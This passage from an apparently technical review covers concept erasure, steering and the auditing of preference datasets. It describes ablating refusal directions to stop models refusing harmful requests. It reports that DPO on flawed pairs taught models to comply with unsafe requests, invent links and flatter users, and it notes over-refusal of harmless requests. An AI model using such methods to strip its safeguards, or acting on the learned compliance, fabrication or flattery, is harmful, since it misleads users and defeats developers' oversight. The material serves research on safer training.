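$$h' = h + (p - z)\,\delta.$$

With balanced classes, this version subtracts half of δ from every chosen activation and adds half of δ to every rejected one. In the two-axis example, the average squared change is 1.25. This version needs labels, which exist for a preference dataset but not for text a model is still writing, so it suits the analysis of stored activations.

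EleutherAI warns that oracle LEACE can make a concept easier to read for nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a single number in the activation is always 0 or 1, and that it is 1 for 60% of chosen responses and 40% of rejected ones. Then $\delta = 0.2$. After the edit, the number is −0.1 or 0.9 for chosen responses and 0.1 or 1.1 for rejected ones. Both averages are 0.5, as the theorem requires, but the exact value now always identifies the label. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label in this way because it applies the same function to every activation.

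### Checking whether a concept is still readable

An obvious check is to train a new linear classifier on the edited activations and see whether it does better than chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li et al., 2026) points out that LEACE always passes this test on the data used to compute it, because a classifier fitted there with logistic loss gives every example the same score, even if the erasure doesn't carry over to new data. The test is informative only on new prompts, and it should include nonlinear classifiers, since LEACE makes the classes' averages equal but not their distributions.

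Even a linear classifier can sometimes still tell chosen responses from rejected ones, because the theorem limits average loss, not accuracy. Suppose a linear score is 1 for 90% of chosen responses, −9 for the other 10%, and 0 for every rejected response. The average score is zero for both groups, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 95% of responses correctly. Such lopsided scores may be rare, but a classifier trained with the usual loss would miss any that exist.

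He and colleagues study a more common problem, in which a concept stays readable within groups. Suppose that rambling is more common in answers to difficult questions. A developer may want to make rambling unreadable both overall and among difficult and easy questions separately, while keeping the difficulty of the question readable. He and colleagues prove that no edit can achieve all of this linearly. If rambling and concise answers have the same mean within each group, $m_1$ for difficult questions and $m_0$ for easy ones, their overall means differ by

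$$\beta\,(m_1 - m_0),$$

where β is the share of difficult questions among rambling answers minus their share among concise ones. Overall erasure requires this to be zero. Since β isn't zero, $m_1$ must equal $m_0$, and no linear classifier can then tell difficult questions from easy ones.

In one medical example, hospitals share chest X-rays as vectors for diagnosing collapsed lungs, and the vectors should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube. After LEACE, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though an attack on all patients together did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. A variant of LEACE that removes the mean difference within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with ordinary LEACE, and leaked about as little within diagnoses. For preference data, the groups could be topics or types of request instead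 of diagnoses.

Belrose and colleagues erased gender from a language model's representations of short biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the right profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, although linear classifiers still couldn't recover gender across the dataset as a whole. This can happen because the erasure makes the average representations of women and men equal overall, but not necessarily within a single profession such as nursing.

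### When the behaviour continues after erasure

Gaintseva and colleagues tried to erase "horse" and "dog" from three chat models, then gave the models prompts such as a request for a short story about a horse. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 on how much it was about the erased concept. The edit had an adjustable strength β, which multiplies the amount that LEACE subtracts, so that β = 1 is exact erasure.

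| Model and erased concept | No edit | β = 1 | β = 3 | Other concepts at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, horses | 8.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 3.3–4.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, dogs | 8.6 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 3.4–4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, horses | 8.7 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 8.3–8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, dogs | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 8.2–8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, horses | 8.7 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 8.3–8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, dogs | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 8.2–8.4 |

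The last column gives the scores for prompts about five other concepts, such as cows and legislators. Without an edit, these scores were between 8.3 and 8.7.

At β = 1 the models kept writing about horses and dogs almost as before. One likely reason is that the word "horse" is in the prompt. Gaintseva and colleagues edited the outputs of the attention layers, using averages from the last token of the prompt, so the word could still reach the output by other routes. They also computed the covariance from the unedited model. Belrose and colleagues warn that an edit at one layer changes the activations at all later ones, so their procedure, concept scrubbing, fits the edits in layer order, each on activations already changed by the earlier edits.

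The edits that did stop the models from writing about horses were not erasures in the theorem's sense. On the data used to fit the edit, strength β changes the mean difference from $\delta$ to $(1 - \beta)\,\delta$. At β = 3 this is $-2\delta$, twice the original size with the opposite sign. The behaviour stopped because the edit pushed the activations far to the other side, where a linear classifier could still detect the concept. Erasure and suppression can thus occur without each other, and a developer who wants both has to test for both.

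A concept can also be easy to read from a layer where the model makes little use of it. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the language model BERT, one layer at a time. This had only mild effects on word prediction up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, although earlier work had found parts of speech easiest to read in earlier layers.

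### Side effects on capability

Erasing gender cost little in the test with biographies, where accuracy in predicting professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing a concept that the model uses constantly costs far more. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed parts of speech from every layer of several language models and measured prediction loss in bits per byte of text:

| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | Word frequencies only |
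|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the damage depends on which directions are removed. In all seven models that Belrose and colleagues tested, LEACE did less damage than orthogonal projection. They conclude that language models rely heavily on parts of speech. That is probably true, but LEACE left Pythia 6.9B with a higher loss than a predictor that uses only how common each token is. A model that had lost only grammar should do better than that, so LEACE probably damaged other abilities too.

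LEACE can also make some activations longer, which orthogonal projection never does. In the two-axis example, it turns $(1, -2)$ into $(4, -0.5)$, which is 1.8 times as long. This growth can build up over many layers, and in early experiments the activations of some models grew until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from growing. The mixture still erases the concept, because $P\delta = 0$ holds for both edits and so for any weighted average of them.

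### Replacing one concept with another

A developer may want to replace a behaviour instead of deleting it, for example to turn toxic answers into helpful ones. An older method subtracts twice the projection onto δ, which reverses the component in that direction. The reversal works both ways, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also does the reverse.

MidSteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, avoids this. Let $c_1$ be the covariance between the activations and the presence of the old concept, and $c_2$ the same for the new concept. (Each is a multiple of the difference in means between texts with and without the concept.) MidSteer finds the smallest edit after which the old concept has the covariance $c_2$. For one pair of concepts, their solution reduces to

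$$h' = h + (c_2 - c_1)\,\frac{c_1^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}(h - \mu)}{c_1^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}c_1}.$$

MidSteer measures the old concept in the same way as LEACE, then subtracts it and adds the new one. If the new concept's term, $c_2$, is zero, the formula is the same as LEACE. In an image generator, MidSteer and the older method turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. However, the older method lowered the match between motorcycle prompts and their pictures from 70.7 to 52.9, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

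The results for toxicity are less clear. In Llama 2 7B, MidSteer at strength 5 lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left helpfulness at 0.117. The older method at the same strength left toxicity at 0.380 and cut helpfulness to 0.029. But at strength 1, where MidSteer's theory holds exactly, toxicity was 0.388, slightly higher than with no edit. In Qwen2.5 14B, toxicity rose from 0.265 to 0.283 at strength 1, and the lowest value at any strength was 0.245. Toxicity doesn't change steadily with strength, so some of these differences are probably noise. MidSteer's clearest advantage here is that it harmed the model's other behaviour less.

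### Why a successful edit does not reveal a location

Researchers often edit one part of a model, see the behaviour change as expected, and conclude that the model represents the behaviour there. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference on a truthfulness experiment by Li and colleagues, who had edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Li and colleagues had picked the heads where a linear classifier best told true answers from false ones.

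The first evidence for these heads came from difference-of-means edits, which worked far better there than at 16 random heads, where they often had no noticeable effect. But a difference of means may be a poor edit at heads where true and false answers are hard to tell apart, even if a better edit exists there. Wang and Veitch therefore treated the true and false answers as preference pairs and used a relative of DPO to train the best possible edit for any given set of heads. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as preference training across all the attention layers, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads.

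They then trained single-head edits at 24 randomly chosen heads. Five of these edits were as effective as full preference training, though a linear classifier did not do well at any of those five heads. If editing any one of several places can control a behaviour, a successful edit at one of them doesn't show that the behaviour is located there. The edit may insert a signal that later layers respond to, whatever the head did before.

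The experiment covers one behaviour in one small model, and the selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that the inference is unreliable. Comparing with equally well-trained edits at random places would be a fairer test than the usual comparison with random places alone.

### Refusal as an example

The best-known case of removing a behaviour through one direction is refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that each chat model they studied had a difference-of-means direction that largely controls whether the model refuses a request. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is strong evidence about behaviour, but it doesn't show that refusal has only one direction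 or location.

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing for safety reasons, because the model lacks an ability, or because a request is too vague. Each kind had its own direction, and related kinds had more similar directions. Steering along any of them still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and removing one left other components of refusal in place. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal.

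Different directions can also act through the same parts of a model. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) computed refusal vectors with three methods. The vectors had cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 with one another, but they worked through largely the same connections between the model's components. A low cosine between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they control a behaviour in different ways. A successful edit is similarly weak evidence of where the behaviour is located.

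Refusal also differs from recognising harm. *Minionese* describes work from 2025 in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for the harmfulness of a request and for refusing it. Some attacks stopped a model from refusing even though its activations still marked the request as harmful. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones, so comparing refused with answered requests mixes the two signals. Pairs of responses to the same request, one declining and one complying, separate them better because much of the request's contribution cancels. If the harmfulness signal remains when refusal fails, developers could use it to flag requests that the model should have declined, provided they test the detector on models whose refusals have failed.

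## Auditing a preference dataset before and after training

A developer who learns before training that a dataset will weaken refusals can change the data instead of repairing the model afterwards. To find out, they can run the pairs through the model and look for concepts that separate chosen from rejected responses. They can then decide which of those concepts the model should learn. After training, they can start from an unwanted behaviour and search for the pairs that taught it.

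### Finding the concepts that separate the two sides

Bhalla and colleagues, a team at the interpretability company Goodfire, audited Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on example answers from the same project, then trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the resulting model's activations. Single SAE features can be very narrow, so the team grouped features that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 clusters, one of which covers discussions of Judaism and Christianity.

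For each pair $i$ and each cluster, they computed

$$u_i = \frac{(\text{features active in the chosen response}) - (\text{features active in the rejected response})}{\text{features in the cluster}},$$

where a feature counts as active if it fires on more than 1% of the response's tokens. If a cluster has four features, and three are active in the chosen response and one in the rejected response, then $u_i = 0.5$. The average of $u_i$ over all pairs is a rough counterpart of δ, but it refers to concepts that people can name.

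An overall average doesn't show where the dataset rewards a concept. If refusals are more common among chosen responses, labellers may have preferred them only for dangerous requests, or for harmless ones too. Bhalla and colleagues sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts in both responses, ignoring which was chosen, and compared the average $u_i$ inside each group with the average elsewhere. This comparison cancels differences that are consistent across the dataset, such as chosen responses being longer. It also gives a score of about zero to any concept that labellers reward equally in every group, so an auditor still needs the overall average.

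With 814 clusters and 512 groups, there are about 417,000 combinations, and some will stand out by chance. Bhalla and colleagues keep a combination only if its effect has the same sign in both halves of the data, a test that about half of all chance effects would pass. Their ranking offers more protection because it uses the smaller of the two halves' effects.

A second version of the audit selects pairs whose prompts share a concept, then looks for differences between their chosen and rejected responses. These prompt clusters often cover only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs.

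### What the audit predicted, and what DPO taught

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on Dolci with DPO and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after training. Across feature clusters, the predicted changes matched the actual ones with $R^2 = 0.9$. The version that starts from prompts reached $R^2 = 0.58$.

The audit evidently predicts broad trends well, but 0.58 is probably a better guide than the higher figure to how it does on rare behaviours. A few clusters with large changes, such as those for formatting, can dominate an $R^2$, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the audit gets nine behaviours out of ten right. The test prompts also came from the training data, and the same SAE measured both the prediction and the outcome.

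The most serious finding was that many pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the user asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer in a fictional world. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters complied with more harmful requests on standard benchmarks, although the largest was trained on a different dataset, Tulu 3. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which developers would want, so the weaker safeguards were partly a side effect of a general shift towards compliance.

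Other problems appeared only with particular kinds of prompt. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the model gave many more links after DPO, and nearly all of them were invented. It praised users for profound-sounding but nonsensical physics questions, which it had previously answered neutrally. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour few developers would think to test for.

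Scores on general sycophancy benchmarks barely changed, so an audit that relied on them would have missed the praise for bad physics. The benchmarks also don't seem to detect Olmo 3's growing tendency to give up correct answers. Blank and colleagues found no preference pair that shows this behaviour, so reading the pairs that an audit flags may not reveal it either.

### Four ways to change what the model learns

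Bhalla and colleagues start from a standard result about preference training. If $r(x, y)$ is the reward for a response and $\pi_0$ is the model before training, the best model after training satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reward is a sum of separate contributions from several concepts, each concept multiplies a response's probability by its own factor. For example, if bullet points add 0.2 to the reward and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a response with bullet points over an otherwise equal one without them by $e^2 \approx 7.4$. To stop the model from learning to use more bullet points, one has to remove that factor.

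The simplest way to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept is to filter the data, by deleting either whole pairs or only the tokens that express the concept. *Inoculation prompting* keeps the data but adds an instruction requesting the concept, such as "use plenty of bullet points", to the training prompts. The instruction already makes bullet points likely, so training does less to teach the model to use them everywhere. The developer drops the instruction after training. Steering during training works similarly, except that the developer adds the concept's direction to the model's activations instead of adding an instruction to the prompts, and stops once training ends.

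*Reward shaping* changes the loss. If $c(y)$ measures how strongly a response expresses the concept, for instance by a dot product with its direction, the DPO loss becomes

$$-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w) - \beta s(y_l) + \lambda\,(c(y_w) - c(y_l))\big)\Big].$$

At the start of training, ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If the chosen response expresses the concept more strongly and the added term is 2, the weight falls to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. If the rejected response expresses it more strongly and the term is −2, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns mainly from pairs whose labels the concept can't explain. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens the concept. Bhalla and colleagues made a model more playful this way, though its general abilities declined as they increased the strength.

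### The goblin test

Bhalla and colleagues tested the four methods on a problem they had planted themselves. They rewrote about 5% of the example answers to mention goblins, and created 13,680 preference pairs in which the chosen response mentioned goblins and the rejected one did not. The resulting model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Applying any of the four methods during DPO greatly reduced this. The researchers also planted cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a reluctance to take sides. Deleting tokens worked less well for these traits, which are spread over a whole response.

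Goodfire's goblin test mainly tests whether its method can fix a problem, though Goodfire presents it as evidence that the method can also find one. Bhalla and colleagues knew which traits they had planted, and computed a difference-of-means direction for each trait from new responses written to show it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset would first have to discover the trait.

The directions were also better at detection than at steering. Each one detected its trait in responses with an F1 score of at least 0.96 out of 1. But on a steering scale from 0 to 2, the best scores ranged from 1.58 for overconfidence down to 0.20 for reluctance to take sides. Reward shaping and filtering only need a direction to detect the trait, which may be one reason they often worked better than steering during training.

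### What they could not fully repair

Natural problems were harder to fix because the unwanted concept overlapped with others. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit at a time (bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules or em dashes). Filtering tokens and reward shaping worked best, but the untargeted habits usually declined too. SAE features were more selective than other detectors but reduced formatting less overall, perhaps because a single feature covers only some uses of bold text.

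For safeguards, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering towards refusal on the chosen responses made the model less sensitive to the refusal direction, as if it had learned to work around the steering. Steering worked better on the rejected responses, which contain the refusals that DPO was suppressing.

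The problems tied to particular prompts were the hardest to fix. The best method reduced, on average, invented links, praise for bad physics, the fan fiction and recognition of which benchmark a question comes from, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and that reduction was partial. Bhalla and colleagues deleted the pairs that matched text patterns relevant to the fan fiction, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger set of similar stories among the example answers from the earlier training stage, so DPO may have strengthened something the model had already learned.

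An audit of preference data alone can't find behaviours a model learned in other stages of training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from the combination of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team warns that this may not hold for other models.

### Tracing a behaviour back to the pairs that taught it

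When a model has already learned an unwanted behaviour, a developer can rank the training pairs by how closely they match it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* tests this on OLMo 2 7B. Before DPO, the model refused requests to write, for example, a message spreading false information about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

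Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, who carried out the work, collected 150 prompts on which the earlier checkpoint refused and the later one complied. From the earlier checkpoint's activations on these responses, they computed a difference-of-means direction $b$ that points from refusal to compliance. Each training pair then gets the score

$$\cos(b, d_i), \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-).$$

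A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as compliance differed from refusal. The top pairs scored about 0.59. In each of the top five, the chosen response complied with a crude, sexual or mocking request and the rejected one declined. The five lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse.

Xiao and Aranguri then changed the dataset of 378,000 pairs, repeated DPO from the earlier checkpoint, and measured harmful responses on 120 held-out prompts from real users, with GPT-5-mini as the judge:

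| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four most problematic source models | 84% |

Removing the pairs did not hurt performance on tests of mathematics, instruction following and unnecessary refusals. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the mathematics score. Removing random pairs served as a control.

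Swapping the labels of pairs that reward compliance should make a model refuse more, whether or not the original labels were right. The success of swapping is therefore weak evidence for Goodfire's view that many of these pairs were mislabelled. For some requests, the right label also depends on a developer's policy. One top-ranked prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and developers could reasonably disagree about which response is better.

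When Xiao and Aranguri changed 30,000 pairs, the direction did better than two alternatives: a language model that compared the toxicity of the two responses, and a method based on training gradients. Both alternatives did better than the direction for the smallest number of pairs removed. Scoring the full dataset cost about \$30 with the direction, \$320 with gradients and \$500 with the language model.

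The \$30 doesn't include finding the direction. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 candidate prompts and generated 100 responses to each from both checkpoints, with and without the formatting instruction. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million responses, compared with 756,000 responses in the training set. A smaller search might have been enough, but their whole procedure may well have cost more than the language model's ranking. The saving is clearer for someone who already has a suitable direction or wants to apply one to several datasets.

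### Scoring data with persona vectors

A developer can also start from a trait they want to avoid, before the model has shown it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are difference-of-means directions for traits such as sycophancy or "evil". Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how these vectors score training data. For a prompt $x$ with the training response $y$, let $y'$ be the model's own response before training. The *projection difference* is

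$$v^\top\big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big],$$

where $v$ is the persona vector. A large positive value means that the training response shows more of the trait than the model would by itself. A cheaper version, the *vector filter*, leaves out $y'$ and scores the training response alone.

For preference pairs, $y'$ can be the rejected response, and the average score over the dataset is then $v^\top\delta$. After computing $\delta$ once, a developer can therefore screen the dataset for hundreds of traits with one dot product each, and needs to score individual pairs only for traits that look worrying.

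Kowal and colleagues derive the projection difference from influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They replace two large matrices with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. They then replace that gradient with the difference in activations. This last step is more an intuition than a proof, because gradients and activations can point in different directions, as they can for BiPO and δ.

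The full method took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, while the shortcuts took 142 seconds (projection difference) and 57 seconds (vector filter). Kowal and colleagues tested the shortcuts on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong. Removing high-scoring examples reduced "evil" answers, and training on only the highest-scoring ones increased them. Training on a full dataset of insecure code produced an evil score of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset produced about 10.

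Both shortcuts worked well when the training examples resembled the situations in which the trait later appeared, as with harmful opinions. They were less reliable when the link between the two was indirect. On a dataset of wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which can also make a model broadly misbehave, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples.

The vector filter did best on more ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues trained a base model on the volunteers' conversations in OASST1. Training on all the English conversations raised a measure of conversational ability from 38 to 67 and the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same ability with an evil score of 0.8. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the scores work for DPO.

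### Predicting changes in values

Researchers who tried to predict how training changes a model's values got less conclusive results. They gave Olmo 3 7B nearly 44,000 questions, each involving a choice between two of 265 values, and ranked the values by how strongly the answers favoured them. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during DPO. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed little.

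They then computed a vector for each value from example answers, took its dot product with the dataset's average activation difference, and checked whether the highest-scoring values rose the most. The rank correlations were mostly positive across several models and datasets. For DPO, activations predicted the changes better than text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning). Using 1% of the data gave similar predictions, which fits the earlier estimates of sample size, since 1% of Dolci is still 2,600 pairs.

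Much of this success may come just from predicting whether the model will refuse more or less. In the original questions, the answer that best expresses a value is often a refusal, so a correct guess about refusals puts many values in roughly the right order. The researchers wrote new questions without refusals, and the values still tended to move together. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) also finds that values fall into groups, and it sorts 266 of them into four categories according to how Olmo 3.1 32B represents them. In all four Olmo models tested, these categories separated the values more cleanly than an existing taxonomy did.

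The method made a wrong prediction for the harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's HH data. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but the trained model became less safe. The likely reason is that even the chosen responses were much less safe than the model's own answers. Suppose the model's own answers score 0 for harmfulness, the chosen responses 3 and the rejected ones 5. Chosen minus rejected is −2, which suggests the model will become safer, but chosen minus the model's own is +3, which suggests it will become more harmful. An auditor should therefore compute both differences.

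δ also says little about how large a change will be. When the researchers trained on 16,000 pairs with the labels swapped, which reverses δ without changing its length, Olmo's values changed more than they did with the original labels. It seems to be easier to push this model towards safety, where its earlier training had already taken it, than away from it.

### Independent evidence

Goodfire is building its auditing methods into Silico, a platform it offers to companies that train models, so it has a commercial interest in the results. Ai2, the non-profit that made Olmo and Dolci, accepts in its own account (Ai2, September 2026) that preference training made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that Goodfire traced part of this effect to pairs in Dolci. Ai2's acceptance carries some weight because the flaw is in its own data. But Ai2 describes Goodfire's experiments without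 rerunning them, and it also has an interest in showing that open data is useful.

The values study supports the finding about safeguards more directly, because it also found, using a different test, that Olmo became less safe during DPO. *Concept Influence* adds evidence that activations can identify harmful training data, though its first author, Matthew Kowal, also worked on the Dolci audit.

Evidence on repairs is more mixed. Another group tried to remove several broad habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, from a scaled-down version of Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. They ranked 25,000 examples with several methods, including one modelled on Goodfire's, then removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusal the main exception. The group suspects that many of these habits come with a general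 shift into the assistant role, which almost any of the examples can cause.

The same group also mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and removed the 6,000 that each method ranked highest. Without any removal, 18.7% of answers were misaligned. This fell to 6.1% with the method modelled on Goodfire's and to zero when a language model judged the examples. On OLMo 2, the language model had done worse than Goodfire's direction. The two comparisons don't contradict each other, because the financial advice may have been easier to recognise by reading it and consisted of single responses instead of preference pairs. They suggest developers should also try a language model before relying on activations.

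No outside group seems to have repeated the test behind the $R^2$ of 0.9. Repeating it would be fairly easy because Ai2 publishes the preference pairs, the intermediate checkpoints and the training recipes. In a stronger test, researchers would use a dataset that Goodfire has not studied, publish their predictions before training, and measure the outcome without the SAE used to make those predictions.

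## What publishing a preference dataset makes easier

Goodfire could trace Olmo 3's weaker refusals to individual pairs because Ai2 had published the pairs. People who want a model to refuse less can download the same files. How much the files help depends on what those people could do without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the *marginal risk* of a model as the risk its release adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. The same comparison applies to the risks and benefits of publishing a dataset.

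### What the data add for different users

People who have downloaded a model's weights can weaken its safeguards without its preference data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning can undo the safeguards of any model. Thousands of open-weight language models are already available in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. By 2024, researchers had also described a difference-of-means direction for refusal. A published safety dataset saves people who want to weaken safeguards the work of collecting examples, and it might give them a better direction than other data would.

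The same dataset may be more useful to someone who wants to repair the model. They can look for the pairs that caused a fault, change them and repeat the training, none of which is possible with the weights alone.

Someone who can reach a model only through an interface gains much less, because they can't read or change its activations. A few companies still let customers fine-tune a closed model, and customers could use a preference dataset for this, although the company can inspect what they upload. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in a similar closed one. The preference pairs can also reveal weaknesses. In Dolci, many chosen responses comply with harmful requests framed as fiction, and a reader who notices this could try such requests in a chat window on any model trained on that data.

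The benefits of publication are also smaller for a closed model, because only the developer can test a repair. Outsiders can still read the pairs and argue about which behaviours they reward.

### Does a model's own data work better than a substitute?

Withholding a developer's own safety data would offer some protection if that data gave a much better refusal direction than other data. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues tested whether it does in October 2026, using Tülu 3 8B, an Ai2 model with public training data. They compared directions from three safety datasets in the model's supervised fine-tuning data with directions from four external datasets. Their control was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven.

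The score is the share of test prompts on which steering could switch the model from refusing a harmful request to complying, or from answering a harmless one to refusing. Both kinds of switch count equally, and the maximum score is 1. Each steering direction came from 256 examples.

| Source of the examples | In Tülu 3's fine-tuning data | Score on Tülu 3 8B | Score on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
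| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, examples left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, examples used in training | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that the model's own safety data give stronger directions than external data. On Tülu, the model's own data lead by 0.066 on average, but the lead falls to 0.012 without Do-Not-Answer, an external set that performed poorly. HH-RLHF, which was not in the fine-tuning data, beat two of the three sets that were.

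The control is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a model's own training data are special. The lead grew to 0.090 on Llama, when it should have shrunk or vanished if having trained on the examples were what mattered. The datasets also ranked nearly the same on both models, except that PKU-SafeRLHF fell from fourth to sixth. CoCoNot allows the cleanest comparison, because only some of its examples were used to train Tülu, and the ones left out worked at least as well. The three datasets from Tülu's training probably do well because they are good collections of refusals and answers, which would make them useful for many models. Bodin and colleagues note that these datasets are effective beyond the model that trained on them. Both models started from the same base model, though, so the results could differ in another family.

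They also tried to guess which examples a model had trained on and build directions from those. On Tülu, the guesses beat random selections from the same pool of datasets by only 0.009 to 0.014, and on Llama they did worse. Someone without access to a developer's training data would therefore have lost very little by picking public examples at random.

The scores are high partly because a prompt counts as switched if any of the tested steering strengths switches it. A single fixed strength would do worse. Several datasets also score close to 1, which leaves little room for real differences between them to show.

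The experiment provides less evidence about preference pairs than the dataset names suggest. Bodin and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, where the two responses in a preference pair give a difference of exactly zero. They compute their directions by comparing different requests, broadly those that call for a refusal with those that call for an answer, and use the responses only to sort the examples into two groups. The 0.977 for HH-RLHF is therefore a result about its prompts and has little to do with which response labellers preferred. The experiment does not test how much a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt would add.

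### What follows for withholding data

None of these experiments tested a release policy, so the following points are inferences from them.

Withholding one dataset protects little where substitutes exist. On Tülu, a person who already has HH-RLHF would gain 0.013 from obtaining WildGuardMix, a difference not much larger than the sampling error. A person who had only Do-Not-Answer would gain 0.26. Since HH-RLHF has been public for years, the smaller figure is the relevant one for refusal. Withholding a dataset could protect much more when no public dataset covers the safeguard, such as one a developer has built for a new kind of hazard, because the first dataset of its kind may add a lot.

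Releasing only part of a dataset gives little protection where a few hundred examples are enough to weaken a broad safeguard. The 256 examples amount to 0.16% of HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 pairs. It may take more pairs if they are free text with noisy labels, but the pessimistic example in the section on sample size came to only 1,700, or about 1% of HH-RLHF. An auditor needs much more data to find rare faults. Some of the prompt clusters in the Dolci audit covered about 260 pairs, and a random 1% sample would contain only two or three pairs from each.

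Narrow, clean preference pairs are the most useful, both to developers and to people who want to remove safeguards. The contrast sets in *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* cover only harmless traits such as verbosity. An equally clean set for a safeguard would help a developer measure it, strengthen it or correct its excesses, but would also help someone else remove it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Deliberately leaving confounds in the data would not solve this, because they would mislead people repairing the safeguard, and a determined attacker could clean the data or use another set.

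Removing a refusal direction doesn't give a model new knowledge, so a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject can comply with a request and still give a useless answer. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole areas of science out of the training data seems to build fairly durable safeguards, while filtering for simpler tendencies such as refusal does not. The evidence is mixed even for knowledge, since one attempt at filtering had little effect in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss. Where filtering works, it limits the harm anyone can do with a direction, whichever dataset the direction came from.

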